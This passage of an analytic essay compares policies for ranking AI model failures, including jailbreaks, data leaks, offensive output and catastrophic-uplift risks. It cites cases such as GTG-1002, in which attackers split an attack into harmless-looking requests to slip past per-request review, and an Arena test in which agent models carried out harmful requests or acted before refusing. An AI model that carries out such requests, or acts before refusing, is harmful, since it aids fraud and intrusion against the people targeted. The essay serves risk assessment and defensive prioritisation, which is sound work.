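The gain to experts is the least certain number in the table. If it is ten times larger, at 0.2 percentage points, the ratio rises to 40 and the expert jailbreak becomes the first failure to fix. If it is ten times smaller, the ratio falls to 0.4 and the jailbreak isn't worth fixing. No affordable trial could tell these cases apart.

The cost of a false alarm matters almost as much. If each blocked request costs a user $10, perhaps because it interrupts a long piece of work, the ratio falls to 1.4 for the universal jailbreak and 0.4 for the expert jailbreak, which then ranks below the insult, whose ratio is 1.2. The leak stays first because its fix blocks few honest requests.

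Attackers may also switch to other models. Suppose 80% of those using the universal jailbreak would move to a rival's model after the fix. The fix would then remove 12% of the harm instead of 60%, and its ratio would drop from 10 to 2, below those of both the expert jailbreak and the insult. This is a realistic worry because the two models that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found cheap to jailbreak, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both come from major developers.

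The last assumption is about whose losses count. If the developer includes the $5 million it expects to lose over the insult, that failure's ratio rises from 3 to about 750. A company may reasonably spend an afternoon protecting $5 million of its own money, but it should record the fix as a business decision. Otherwise the same arithmetic will put embarrassing failures ahead of dangerous ones.

### Catastrophic uplift always first

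Few teams will estimate all these numbers for every report, so a developer may prefer a standing policy. One option is to deal first with any failure that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic came close to this with biology when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon, and misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. After the August update, Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists remained unable to use Fable 5 for drug development.

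The problem with always fixing "catastrophic" failures first is that nobody knows the odds of a rare disaster. A $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10,000 if its probability is one in a million, but $1 million if its probability is one in 10,000. Under this policy, anyone who can describe a frightening enough scenario can move a failure to the top of the list, and the data leak may never get fixed.

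Unknown odds are still a poor reason to ignore the failure. In the table, the expert jailbreak's ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 40. If both extremes are equally likely, the average is about 20, five times the ratio from the middle estimate. Some caution beyond the average also makes sense, because nobody can undo an epidemic the way a bank can refund a theft.

A developer can limit which failures get priority by requiring evidence of added capability. If the failure is dangerous biological advice, a biologist can judge how useful the advice is without knowing how likely an attack is. The developer can restrict the model while the biologist works, and lift the restriction if the advice turns out to be useless.

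The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. Raters can also check whether a new jailbreak fits one of these predictions, and revise their estimate if events contradict it.

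### Evidence of real attacks overrides scores

Software security teams increasingly fix flaws that attackers are already using before flaws with high severity scores. Under the same policy, AI developers would rank failures by evidence of actual misuse instead of guesses about who might misuse them. This would require constant monitoring, and Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

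For the worst failures, however, the evidence comes too late, because the first confirmed attack may be the disaster itself. The policy could also lead a team to prioritize trivial misuse. Even if records show that 50 people have used the known recipe, the model has given them almost no added capability, because they could have found the recipe with a search.

Both problems shrink if the developer uses evidence to update the estimate of harm instead of overriding the calculation. For example, if the developer finds that thieves used the data leak against 40 companies last month, the leak would affect 480 companies a year at that rate instead of 200. Its ratio would rise from 30 to 72, while the recipe's would barely change. A lack of known attacks should lower an estimate only if the developer would probably have noticed any that occurred.

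### Embarrassment only breaks ties

This policy stops developers from putting off the fix for a dangerous failure to deal with a viral screenshot. A critic could say that exact ties are so rare that embarrassment would almost never count. The critic could add that the Fable 5 shutdown showed how much customers can lose when a developer takes too little notice of alarm outside the company.

The estimates are so rough that a ratio of 3 is effectively tied with a ratio of 4. Treating ratios within a factor of two as ties would let the viral insult be fixed before the expert jailbreak, which is acceptable if fixing the insult takes an afternoon but not if it takes a month. A threatened ban or a regulator's deadline can be counted separately, as harm to customers if the repair is late. With those two additions the policy works well, though it settles only a small part of the order in which failures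 are fixed.

### A fixed share of effort for each kind

A developer could instead reserve, say, half of its effort for catastrophic misuse, 30% for attacks on deployed systems and 20% for offensive content and needless refusals. This looks wasteful by the figures in the table, because a dollar spent on the leak averts $30 of harm, compared with $3 for the insult.

The waste is smaller than it looks because closing the leak costs only $600,000, and any money beyond that has to go elsewhere. Staff also specialise. The biologist who judges laboratory advice can't repair the mail assistant, so a company with separate teams already has something like fixed shares.

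Reserving effort also depends less than the other three policies on estimating the odds of a disaster correctly. If a developer has underestimated the risk from the expert jailbreak by a factor of ten, a single ranked list might leave it unfixed for months while staff make easier repairs, but a team that works only on catastrophic misuse would reach it anyway. The share of effort each team gets is arbitrary, and managers will be tempted to keep it after the risks have changed. A sensible developer would review the shares every few months, let idle staff help other teams, and use the priority rule within each team.

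### Which criterion would have caught real misuse

Readers can check the criteria against real cases, although these include only misuse that someone detected and made public. Linder and colleagues discuss GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic described in 2025. The attackers split their work into many requests that each seemed to contribute little to the attack.

A rater using these criteria would not have flagged any of those requests on its own, because none would have made an embarrassing screenshot or breached the developer's own systems, and each appeared to add little capability. The requests were dangerous in combination. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each step alone and an 80% chance with a model. Help with one step raises the chance of completing all ten from 0.10% to 0.16%. Help with every step raises it to 10.7%. A rater who scored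 the ten requests separately and added up the gains would get about 0.6 percentage points, but the true gain is 10.6.

Rating added capability could therefore have caught GTG-1002 in advance only if the rater had judged the whole task. Linder and colleagues accept that their method, which rates single requests, must be combined with controls that track what a user does across many requests.

Grok's sexualised images of real people in late 2025 and early 2026 were easier to foresee. A careful uplift test would have flagged the tool before release. An exploitability test would have missed it, since nobody had to break into anything. Judging embarrassment by actual publicity would have been too late for the first victims, but a manager who imagined the headlines beforehand would probably have stopped the launch.

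Exploitability was a better guide with EchoLeak, a flaw Microsoft fixed before any known attack. When a warning leads to a fix in time, there is no attack to record, so a list of real attacks will tend to understate how useful exploitability is.

*首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of how often models carry out harmful requests from real users. The testing company Arena selected 735 such requests from 180,000 conversations, covering hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave them to 15 open-weight models working as agents in a test environment without internet access. The models carried out the request in about 15% of runs, and more often for scams (18.9%) than for hacking (11.6%). When Arena tried each request five times, 28.8% succeeded at least once.

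These attempts were made in a test, so they don't measure real harm. But they suggest that scams deserve more attention than their low profile would bring. A single fraudulent email isn't a scandal or a security breach, and the model may add little to each fraud, but the uplift formula multiplies that small gain by a large number of fraudsters.

Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after taking some action. A rater who reads only the final answer would record a successful refusal, even if the agent had already sent an email.
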